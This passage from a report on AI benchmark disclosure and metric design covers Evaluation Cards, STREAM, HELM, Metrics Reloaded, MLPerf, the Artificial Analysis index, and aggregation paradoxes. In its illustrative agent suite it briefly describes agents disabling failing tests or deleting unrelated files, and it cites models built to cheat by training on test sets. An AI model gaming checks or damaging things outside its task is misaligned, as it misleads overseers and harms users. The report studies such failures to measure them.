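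A claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% "on MATH" is therefore restated as 99.4% accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as listed in the Artificial Analysis index. Scores that differ in any of these details are different measurements, even if a launch table would list them under the same name.

The software then computes four signals. The reproducibility signal covers the settings needed to repeat a test. For ordinary tests, these are temperature and maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

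- reproducibility gap = 1 if any required setting is blank, and 0 otherwise

Passing this check doesn't make a test repeatable, because the list leaves out the prompt and the reasoning effort. OpenAI varied the reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra.

The completeness signal applies to the benchmark, not to any model's score. Each of the 28 fields gets a value *s* between 0 and 1. For example, a field with two of its four parts filled gets 0.5.

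- completeness = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₈) / 28

The provenance signal records whether a score came from the developer, a third party or a collaboration, and whether anyone else has reported one. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark. The comparability signal applies when there are at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric:

- divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible score − minimum possible score)

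The card flags any divergence above 0.05, either between different set-ups used by one tester or between different testers. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% on one site to 98.9% on another, a divergence of 0.142. The formula needs a metric with a fixed minimum and maximum, so it wouldn't work for the bank balance in Vending-Bench 2 unless someone chose a maximum.

### A card for one real score

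*Evaluation Cards* includes the record of a test that the AI company Writer ran on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The table presents that record as a card, with the signals worked out from the definitions above.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family and benchmark | GPQA Diamond |
| Composite | None |
| Split | None, the whole set |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
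| Score | 0.8434 |
| Harness | Writer's own, called wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Date of test | 18 April 2026 |
| Reproducibility | Gap, since the printed record shows no temperature or output limit |
| Completeness | Probably about 93%, the usual level for a benchmark with a compiled description |
| Provenance | Third party |
| Comparability | Needs a second score |

The printed record omits the number of questions and runs. But 0.8434 matches 167 correct answers out of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so Writer probably ran each question once. The description attached to the score is less helpful because it covers the full GPQA set of 448 questions. According to the record, Writer took the questions from a copy on another user's account, not from the benchmark's own repository. The copy may well be identical, but readers could not have checked that from a launch table.

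OpenAI's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would fit the same address system, with the offline set as the split and the partial score as the metric. Its card would show a first-party result with a reproducibility gap, because OpenAI didn't report the step limit. Claude Opus 5 would get a comparability flag on the same metric, because Anthropic's 75.4% is 5.2 points higher than the benchmark team's 70.2%.

Like other disclosure standards, Evaluation Cards covers only published results, so a card wouldn't reveal OpenAI's missing binary score or how many versions of a model a developer had tried. The team deliberately left out decisions made before and during testing because they leave no published trace. The one exception is a field for linking to a preregistration (a plan published before the test), which was empty for every benchmark in the database. Contamination appears only in free-text notes that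 don't count towards completeness, and the team lists this as the most important gap to fill. Evaluation Cards is therefore most useful for revealing when a score benefited from a favourable harness or compute budget, and does little about best-of-27 selection on Chatbot Arena.

### What the audit counted

The team applied the format to its whole database, which held 101,955 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of 4 June 2026. These figures and those below come from the paper's main text; the abstract gives 101,843 results.

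| Finding | Share | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness of documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |

The output limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the limits were always missing. The team also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and a third party reported results for. On average, third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied 0.0%.

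A field may be blank because the developer never published the setting or because the program that collected the score failed to record it. Much of the database comes from leaderboards, which usually list only the score. Some developers do publish their settings, so an average of exactly zero across 180 pairs suggests that the collection process explains much of the missing data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published after the audit, gives the temperature.

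Newer figures strengthen this suspicion. The live *Evaluation Cards* site now covers 134,652 combinations, and 78% of them lack at least one setting, down from 96.5%. The site labels its fields differently, so the two figures may not be comparable. Still, developers can hardly have documented tens of thousands of old scores within months. If the site still includes the old results unchanged, only about two-thirds of the new ones lack a setting, so the overall percentage depends heavily on which sources the team adds.

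The team concedes that its database is not a census and that the results it collected probably differ from those it missed. It also argues that the gaps are in the public record itself, so any platform using the same sources would have them too. That is true, but a temperature setting missing from the leaderboard might be in the system card. The 96.5% is best read as the share of results whose settings were not in the database, not as a measure of how much developers withhold.

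The median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, is even easier to misread, because it mostly reflects how far the project had got in compiling its own benchmark descriptions. These descriptions supply most of the fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one when the team ran the audit, so the median falls among those without one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, had 26 of its 28 fields filled. Some benchmarks without a description may have excellent papers that the software had not yet processed.

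Third parties supply 92% of the reports on the live site, so the single reporter behind the 98.2% figure is usually an independent tester rather than the developer. More organisations report scores for well-known models and benchmarks. Nineteen had reported scores for GPT-5, and 166 of the 401 models tested on MMLU-Pro had scores from at least two. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of scores on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent scores can also change the most when the harness changes, so they seem the most useful ones for outside testers to check.

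### Why disagreement is either 7.2% or 51.9%

The team gives two figures for how often testers' scores differ by more than the 5% threshold. The first is 7.2% of model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. The second is 51.9% (94 of 181) of groups of scores that share a model, a benchmark and a metric. The paper calls the two figures equivalent, but they measure different things.

About 900 of the 49,865 pairs (1.8%) have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of those is about 65 pairs. In most of the 900, the parties seem to have reported different things, such as accuracy on the whole benchmark and accuracy on one subject. Such scores can't diverge, but they stay in the denominator and make agreement look common. Only 181 groups contained scores that the software could compare.

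The 94 diverging groups belong to about 65 pairs, and the other 87 groups can belong to at most 87 more. So at most about 152 pairs have comparable scores, and at least about 43% of those pairs diverge on some metric. For a reader who has found two scores for the same thing, 43% (of pairs) or 51.9% (of groups) is a much better guide than 7.2% to how often such scores disagree.

Even so, some of these disagreements are probably false. When the team checked samples of 200 names of each type, its software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, but only 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. A wrong match can put two different tests in one group. The paper's example of a disagreement on MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.2, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may well belong to different models.

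The threshold is also the same for tests of any size, as the team acknowledges. A difference of two answers is enough to raise a flag on a 30-question test. A three-point gap on a 10,000-question test would not raise one, even though it would almost certainly not be due to chance. The live site now lists disagreement between parties as 21% but doesn't show which denominator is used.

### Three developers' reports compared with STREAM

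Reading developers' reports is a better but much slower test of disclosure than using software, which can miss what a developer has published. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) read the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed available.

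| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for one test | 11 of 20 on one, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question and answer | No | No | No |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance | No | No | No |
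| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally were partly or fully met by at least one developer, and eight were fully met by at least one. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. Google DeepMind, for instance, could have taken human scores for several tests from published papers.

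Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick all the correct answers, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't concealment. But readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3 in an ability that had improved.

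The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

All three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade the reports differently. As a precaution, two of them graded most tests independently before all three settled the disagreements, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. However, only one person made the first assessment of Gemini's report. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison describes what developers disclosed unprompted and can't show whether they disclose more once a standard exists.

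A developer could score full marks on STREAM with a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this. They say that STREAM grades the reporting, and that a flawed test can comply as long as outsiders can see its flaws. The Evaluation Cards team worries that developers will present high completeness as proof of quality, so it gives no grades or pass marks, but it admits that it can't fully prevent the misreading. These replies are fair, but they rely on someone with the expertise and time to read the form and judge the test.

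### Publishing the result on every item

Disclosure forms can't reveal flaws that even the test's builders don't know about, and finding those flaws usually takes item-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that every benchmark run already produces such data, which testers routinely discard after computing the average. To show that sharing it is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry contains the original item, the input the model received, the model's settings, its answer and the score for that answer.

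They used the collection to look for bad questions with two measures that designers of school and psychological tests have long used:

- difficulty index of an item = the average share of the available marks that models earned on it (so a higher value means an easier item)
- discrimination of an item = the correlation, across models, between the mark on that item and the total on all the others

A good question has a clearly positive discrimination, because models that do well elsewhere should do well on it too. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, meaning that some otherwise strong models did worse on them than weak ones. Such questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of them than MMLU, which supports its designers' claim that it is a cleaner test, though the two sets of results came from different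 models.

A more striking example is a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles. The model reads that sheep are afraid of mice, that wolves are afraid of mice, that Emily is a wolf and so on, and must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to get them right. One group consisted of exactly the 240 puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another consisted almost entirely of puzzles whose answer was "wolf". If the task measured only deduction, the answer to a puzzle should not have affected its group, so part of a model's score apparently depended on which animals it was inclined to name. A developer could have fully documented how it produced its bAbI score without anyone noticing this problem.

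Item-level data also permits paired comparisons of two models. It is harder to present misleadingly than an average because outsiders can rescore the answers under a different rule. For example, they could have calculated OpenAI's missing binary score on OSWorld from its 82 task scores.

Publishing test items can lead to contamination. The researchers reply that secrecy has drawbacks too, because a public list of items helps developers filter them out of their training data, and published answers help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. The researchers would also allow private test sets, access for approved users only, and release after a delay. The list helps with filtering only if developers want to filter. A delay protects the test better, but it prevents anyone from checking a launch table in the weeks when customers and journalists rely on it most.

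The researchers argue that publishing a test's results does not require rerunning it, so the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading files. They acknowledge that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort from many people.

Testers can avoid much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by publishing the results for each item without the questions. A paired comparison needs only an identifier for each item and the mark each model received, and neither reveals the question. A benchmark owner could release both on launch day, even for a private test. The owner could also calculate each item's discrimination and send items with suspicious values to an outside reviewer, who would need to see the questions to tell whether they were faulty.

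## Proposals for a fixed set of metrics in each domain

A developer can comply with every disclosure standard and still leave out a benchmark's primary metric, such as the binary score on OSWorld 2.0. A suite standard can prevent this by requiring particular scores.

### What a suite standard must settle

The authors of a suite standard have to decide:

- which tasks belong to the domain
- which benchmarks and metrics cover it
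- which harness and compute budget testers must use
- who runs the tests
- how the suite changes from one version to the next
- when a benchmark leaves it

Developers still make any decision that a fixed set of metrics leaves open. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. If a suite listed benchmarks but didn't fix the effort level, developers could choose where in that 23-point range to report a score.

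Who runs the tests matters for a similar reason. Developers can have results ready on launch day, but they can also try several set-ups first. Independent testing removes that opportunity, but the tester needs money and early access to the model.

A fixed set of metrics should get a new version number when the grading changes, even if the questions stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade answers in its index, and scores rose slightly because the grading became more robust. Anyone who compared an older model's score from before the upgrade with a newer model's score from after it would have credited the newer model with part of that rise.

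Retirement is harder to write a rule for. A benchmark should go when it no longer separates the best models, but Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, observe that the field lacks a clear way to define and measure that point. One possible rule is to retire a test when the gap between the first and sixth models is less than twice the standard error of their difference. For the lowest and highest of the six GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table of 3 September 2026, the calculation is:

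- standard error = √(0.926 × 0.074 / 198 + 0.960 × 0.040 / 198) = 2.3 points

The 3.4-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so this rule would have retired the test. Artificial Analysis dropped it from the index the next day, calling it saturated. A rule fixed in advance would also stop an owner from retiring a test because a favoured model does badly on it.

### HELM: a grid of scenarios and metrics

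*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022), presents the best-known suite of this kind. The suite is organised by scenario, a combination of task, domain and language, such as summarising news articles in English. The core of HELM is a grid of 16 scenarios and seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers measured 98 of the 112 cells. Earlier collections usually had one metric per dataset, so readers could not see how accuracy traded off against other qualities on the same task.

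Holistic Evaluation of Language Models chose its metrics by listing the 32 qualities it found studied at major AI conferences and keeping those that anyone can measure from a model's inputs and outputs. It excluded privacy because measuring it requires knowledge of how the developer built the model, and reliability and security because they depend on the wider system. This procedure is open and easy to repeat, but it can exclude equally important qualities simply because they are hard to measure from outside.

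Before HELM, published results for the average model covered 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three. Even that figure includes results from later papers by other people, who tested under their own conditions. Two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no dataset in common in their original papers. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts and raised the average to 96.0%. This cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. The increase came from one university group running the tests itself, since no developer had to report anything.

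A model's score can depend heavily on how the prompt is formatted. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when each possible answer came in its own prompt, but 30.2%, barely above guessing, when the options appeared together as in an exam. The format that suited one model best did not always suit another, so using the same format for every model will favour some of them.

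HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. GPT-6 Astra, released three months later, will therefore not appear on them. Anyone can still run the software on a new model, but some tests may break as companies change their interfaces and withdraw old models.

### Metrics Reloaded: choosing metrics from the problem

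Liang and colleagues applied the same seven categories wherever they could. But *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) standardised the procedure for choosing metrics in biomedical image analysis and let the metrics vary.

They did so because a respectable metric can badly misjudge a medical problem. A common metric for models that outline structures in a scan is the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of pixels an expert marked and *B* the set the model marked, then

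- Dice = 2 × (pixels in both *A* and *B*) / (pixels in *A* + pixels in *B*)

Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, and a model outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one. Its Dice score is 2,000 / 2,010, or 99.5%, although it missed half the tumours. Finding tumours is a detection problem, and the companion paper *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists using pixel-counting metrics like Dice for detection as a common error in the field.

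Under Metrics Reloaded, a researcher first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of yes-or-no and multiple-choice items. The items cover what matters in the application, the size and shape of the structures, the balance of classes in the data, and the kind of output the model gives. A flowchart then leads from the answers to a set of metrics. Planning radiotherapy requires exact contours, so the flowchart leads to boundary metrics. In cell tracking, the cells' centres may matter more. The metrics for the two tasks should differ even though the same neural network could serve both.

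Two of the recommendations would also make gaming harder. One is to choose metrics from different families, usually one that measures overlap and one that measures the distance between boundaries. The other is to avoid choosing a metric because the model was trained to optimise it, which is common with Dice.

A consortium of 73 experts developed the flowchart through five workshops and nine surveys. Each part needed more than 75% agreement, and no more than 7% of the experts objected to any part in the final round. Maier-Hein and colleagues relied on consensus because no method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another. All other suites have the same limitation, but few of their makers acknowledge it as plainly.

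The framework leaves some choices to researchers' preference, such as whether to report Dice or the closely related intersection over union, which equals Dice / (2 − Dice). A Dice score of 90%, for example, corresponds to an intersection over union of 82%. Either choice is harmless within a single paper, since both metrics rank results for the same image identically. But a reader can't convert an average over many images exactly, so two papers that made different choices are hard to compare. A strict suite standard would settle such choices arbitrarily, which would be better than leaving them open.

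### MLPerf and AILuminate: rules for submission and review

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs two suites with much more formal rules. MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its main training metric is the time a system needs to reach a fixed level of quality on a fixed task, so a company can't gain speed by accepting a worse model. In the "closed" division, every entrant must use an equivalent model and procedure, so differences in time come from the hardware and software. Entrants who want to change the model can use the "open" division, and MLCommons lists their results separately.

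Entrants also hand over their code and logs, and competitors inspect one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes a round of results. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to find rule violations. A similar review for language models would have shown rivals the undisclosed step limits and tools behind a launch table before any customer saw the score. However, MLPerf entrants can choose which tests in the suite to enter, so a company can still skip those it would do badly on. The companies that sell the hardware also help write the rules.

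The MLCommons benchmark AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers. The first full version, from December 2024, covered 12 hazard categories. MLCommons gives developers a set of practice prompts but keeps the official ones hidden. It publishes one of five grades for each system, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mostly on how the system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models.

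Broad grades give developers less reason to pursue gains of a few tenths of a point. They also encourage developers to get just over a grade boundary and stop, a pattern known in other fields as a threshold effect.

### The Artificial Analysis index: a commercial suite

The Artificial Analysis index is probably the closest thing to a common suite for general language models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis picks the tests, runs them on each notable new model and publishes its prompts, settings and weights. The October 2026 version contains nine tests. No committee approved the index, and developers don't have to submit anything.

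| Test | Task | Weight | Private tasks or answers | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
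| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research physics | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and guessing | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models each lead at least one test, which is a good argument for a fixed list of tests. Moonshot AI could truthfully advertise Kimi K3.1 Pro as first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it is 12 points behind the overall leader on the index.

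Artificial Analysis chooses tests for their resemblance to real work, their remaining difficulty and, increasingly, their secrecy. Selecting for difficulty can favor models whose results were not used in the selection. For CritPt v2, the company started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Suppose one of the seven solves those 30 and 20 of the other 40, while a model outside the group solves 27 and 23. Both solve 50 of the full 70, but on the remaining 40 the first scores 50% and the outside model scores 57.5%, a lead of 7.5 points.

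The choice of tests can also change how far open-weight models appear to trail the leader. The best one was three points behind in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The new tests' content or difficulty is at least as likely to explain the change as the secrecy of some tests, which could have widened the gap if makers of open-weight models had trained for the public ones. This is because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public.

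### Whether several metrics are harder to game than one

The usual argument for suites of metrics is that a developer can't easily inflate many numbers at once. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends a "slate of metrics" for this reason and advises against combining them into a single score. The paper takes the idea from a 2009 management article by Andrew Likierman, who wrote that gaming several metrics at once is much harder than gaming one. His main example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including integrity, quality of work and service to clients.

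This is thin evidence. The example shows that a firm changed its system, but not that gaming declined. Most of the seven criteria also require judgment, so if they are harder to game, that may be because a person has to assess them.

A better example in the same paper comes from the English health service, which in the 2000s set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals met it by cancelling planned operations and moving the staff, or by making patients wait in ambulances outside. A second metric counting cancelled operations would have exposed the first tactic. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen within that time. The survey was useful because the hospitals didn't control it, whereas another hospital statistic might have changed in the same way as the official one.

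The value of extra metrics depends on how far the same trick or stroke of luck moves all of them. Take two equally good models, and let chance and incidental advantages decide which leads on each of *k* metrics. The probability that a given model leads on all of them is

- 1 / 2ᵏ if the leads are independent
- 1 / (*k* + 1) if each pair of leads has a correlation of 0.5 (and the differences follow a normal distribution)
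- 1 / 2 if all the metrics move together

| Number of metrics | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |

Ten half-correlated metrics protect against a system winning on every metric by chance about as well as three or four independent metrics do, and ten perfectly correlated metrics protect no better than one.

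The correlation that matters here is between the undeserved parts of the scores. Physics and chemistry exams may rank models similarly because able models do well on both, even though a lucky run on one doesn't help on the other. But if both exams are multiple-choice, training on that format will raise both scores. Similarly, if ten coding benchmarks share a harness that happens to suit a model, its scores on all ten will benefit. Public test sets also share a weakness, because models can be trained on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes models deliberately built to cheat by training on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM's lighter version.

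HELM's results show that metrics can overlap heavily even in a carefully designed suite. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across its scenarios, partly because Liang and colleagues measured robustness and fairness as accuracy after changes such as typing errors or a switch of dialect. The extra metrics still revealed some failures. The model TNLG v2 had the third-best accuracy on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after small changes to the text. Calibration overlapped less with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

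A metric protects best against gaming when the easiest way to improve another metric would worsen its own score. For example, the easiest way to shorten training time is to stop too early, but the model would then miss MLPerf's fixed quality target. A suite with four such metrics would probably be harder to game than one with twenty accuracy scores.

### An illustrative suite for software agents

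The following suite is only an illustration, and no organisation has adopted it. Its domain is changes to existing software projects in response to a written request. A third party holds 100 private tasks and runs each model five times per task, in one shared harness with a fixed budget. Developers may add a second column with results from their own product's harness. The five required metrics are:

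- success rate = successful runs / all runs, with a 95% interval
- cost per success = total spending, including failed runs / successful runs
- reliability = tasks solved in all five runs / all tasks
- side-effect rate = runs with at least one harmful side effect / all runs
- change = the new model's success rate minus its predecessor's, on the same version of the suite

A harmful side effect is an action that breaks an explicit restriction or damages something outside the task, such as deleting unrelated files or disabling a failing test. The table shows invented results for two releases from the same developer.

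| Metric | Previous release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66% ± 9 points | 70% ± 8 points |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Reliability | 64% | 61% |
| Side-effect rate | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Change | | +4.0 ± 4.4 points |

In an ordinary launch table, the developer would print the new model's 70% next to its predecessor's 66%. The other rows show that the new model costs more, does more damage and is less reliable. It is less reliable because it solves 60 tasks every time and another 20 about half the time, whereas its predecessor solved 64 every time and four about half the time. A customer who can check the results and try again might still prefer the new model, but one who wants to run an agent unattended overnight probably wouldn't.

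The interval on the change includes zero, so the new model may be no better on other tasks of this kind. Without results for each task, the interval would have been ±12 points. To get the narrower interval, the tester has to rerun the old model on the current version of the test before the developer withdraws that model.

Parts of this suite already exist elsewhere. According to Artificial Analysis, a task on AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the agent breaks any of the task's restrictions, however much of the work it completed. That is a strong deterrent, but readers can't tell from the average whether an agent failed without causing harm or completed the work and caused damage, so the illustrative suite reports side effects in a separate row. The company also runs a data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, on which models get credit for a task only if they solve it in all five attempts.

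Some ways of improving one metric worsen another. More reasoning raises the success rate but also the cost, and switching off a failing test adds a harmful side effect. An agent that refuses anything risky would have a low side-effect rate but also a low success rate. Success and reliability are more closely related, since an agent that rarely succeeds can't succeed five times in a row. An agent trained on the suite's tasks could improve on every metric at once, which is why the tasks are private.

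The suite should also include a simple baseline, such as a cheap model with a minimal harness, because a success rate of 70% is much less impressive if the baseline gets 65%. Heumüller and Ortmeier found that 15 of the 24 code-review studies they examined had compared new systems only with other opaque models. They built two simple models to predict which changes reviewers would reject, and these matched or beat more complex systems.

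### The case against fixed suites

Fixed suites become outdated as models improve. HELM's core scenarios in 2022 included judging whether film reviews were positive, a task of little use for evaluating a model in 2026, and none of them involved an agent working through a long task. A law that had adopted the list would have required developers to keep reporting results on it. Commercial operators can update their suites faster, but this reduces continuity. According to Artificial Analysis's published version history, all nine tests in its October index had been added or revised in September or October, so none of the January tests remained in the index unchanged. The company had delayed updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided in September that it could wait no longer.

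Building replacements is also hard. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

The best way to deal with lag is to keep the metrics fixed for longer than the tasks. Cost per success and reliability will mean the same thing in five years, even if every task has changed. When the tasks change, the owner can run several models on both versions for a while, so that readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the new tasks. The metrics will also need occasional review, since none of HELM's seven categories covered an agent deleting the wrong files.

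Suites also favour whoever writes them. Artificial Analysis wrote two of the nine tests in its own index, with 30% of the weight. Cognition, Zapier and Surge AI, which all have products or services to sell, wrote tests that carry another 25%. None of this shows bias, and Artificial Analysis takes some precautions, such as grading AA-Briefcase with a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But a test's author decides what counts as good work, and competitors have to accept that definition or look worse. Large panels like the one behind Metrics Reloaded dilute any one member's interests, but they are slow. That consortium held its first workshop in December 2020 and was still at work in 2022.

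The objection about local needs is the hardest to answer with a single list. HELM began with English only, and the Artificial Analysis index is still mainly in English, with a separate index for other languages. A hospital in Cairo that wants a model for Arabic records would learn little from either. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reused HELM's software to fill part of this gap, and its results could not have been shown by an English leaderboard. Four of its top ten models were multilingual open-weight ones, while open-weight models trained or fine-tuned specifically for Arabic did worse, possibly because they were older.

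*HELM Arabic* suggests a workable compromise, in which a standard requires everyone to report a small core of metrics and lets each country, profession or industry add its own tests in the same format. A small core is cheaper to run and maintain, and it leaves less for any one author to control. However, developers could again choose among the additions and publish only those on which their models score well. To limit this, the standard could require them to register the additions they plan to run before seeing any results, and to leave a visible blank for any they decide not to publish.

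## Combining many metrics into one ranking

When a developer leaves a blank in a table of scores, readers can see it, but many dashboards combine the scores into a single ranking that hides it. To produce the ranking, the operator must decide how to treat missing scores, how much each metric should count and which models to include. Developers can exploit these decisions to move up the ranking without raising any score.

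### Missing scores

In this invented example, an operator ranks two models by the average of whatever scores their developers reported.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average of reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Model B | 78% | 68% | not reported | 73.0% |

Model B ranks first although it lost to Model A on both tests they share. It would deserve first place only if it had scored more than 54% on the third test, and readers can't know whether it did. Leaving out a test raises a model's average whenever the model's score on it is below its average on the other tests. A developer therefore gains by skipping a hard test even if its model would beat every rival on it. If A's developer also dropped the third test, A's average would rise to 75% and A would return to first place, but nobody would be reporting results on the hard test.

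The operator could count a missing score as zero, which would cut B's average to 48.7%. That removes the incentive to omit tests, but it also penalizes a text-only model for having no score on an image test. The operator could instead compare each pair of models only on the tests that both report. This puts A ahead of B, but with more models it may not produce a ranking. Suppose X reports tests 1 and 2, Y reports tests 2 and 3, and Z reports tests 1 and 3. If X beats Y on test 2, Y beats Z on test 3 and Z beats X on test 1, each model loses to another, so none is clearly first.

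An operator can avoid most missing scores by running every test itself, as Artificial Analysis does for its index. But even a complete table of scores may not determine how the models should be ranked.

### Arrow's theorem with metrics as voters

Each metric can rank models as a voter ranks candidates, so researchers have used voting theory to combine several metrics into one ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), for example, proposes voting rules for ranking AI systems and examines how robust the rankings are when some task scores are missing.

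The best-known result in voting theory is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate it for benchmarks. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule for combining the metrics' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
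- Weak Pareto: if every metric puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no single metric always decides the final order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the final order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on where any third model stands.

Every rule has to break at least one of these conditions, even though each sounds modest. Ranking models by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator. Ranking each pair of models by which one wins on more metrics can break social ordering, and averaging each model's ranks across metrics breaks independence.

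Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models on each metric. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls benchmarks that combine these orders ordinal and those that average the scores cardinal. An average can meet Arrow's other conditions because it also uses the size of each gap, but it then depends on the units. If a benchmark adds accuracy to speed, for example, measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds can change the ranking. Even when every score is a percentage, a test on which models differ by 40 points will affect the average far more than one on which they differ by four.

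### A cycle in HELM's results

Gordienko and colleagues found a case of inconsistent votes in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The following figures are for the Formal Logic subject. Lower is better for time and answer length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
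| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 bytes |

If each metric has one vote, the results are:

- GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two to one, on accuracy and length.
- Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, on accuracy and time.
- GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one, on time and length.

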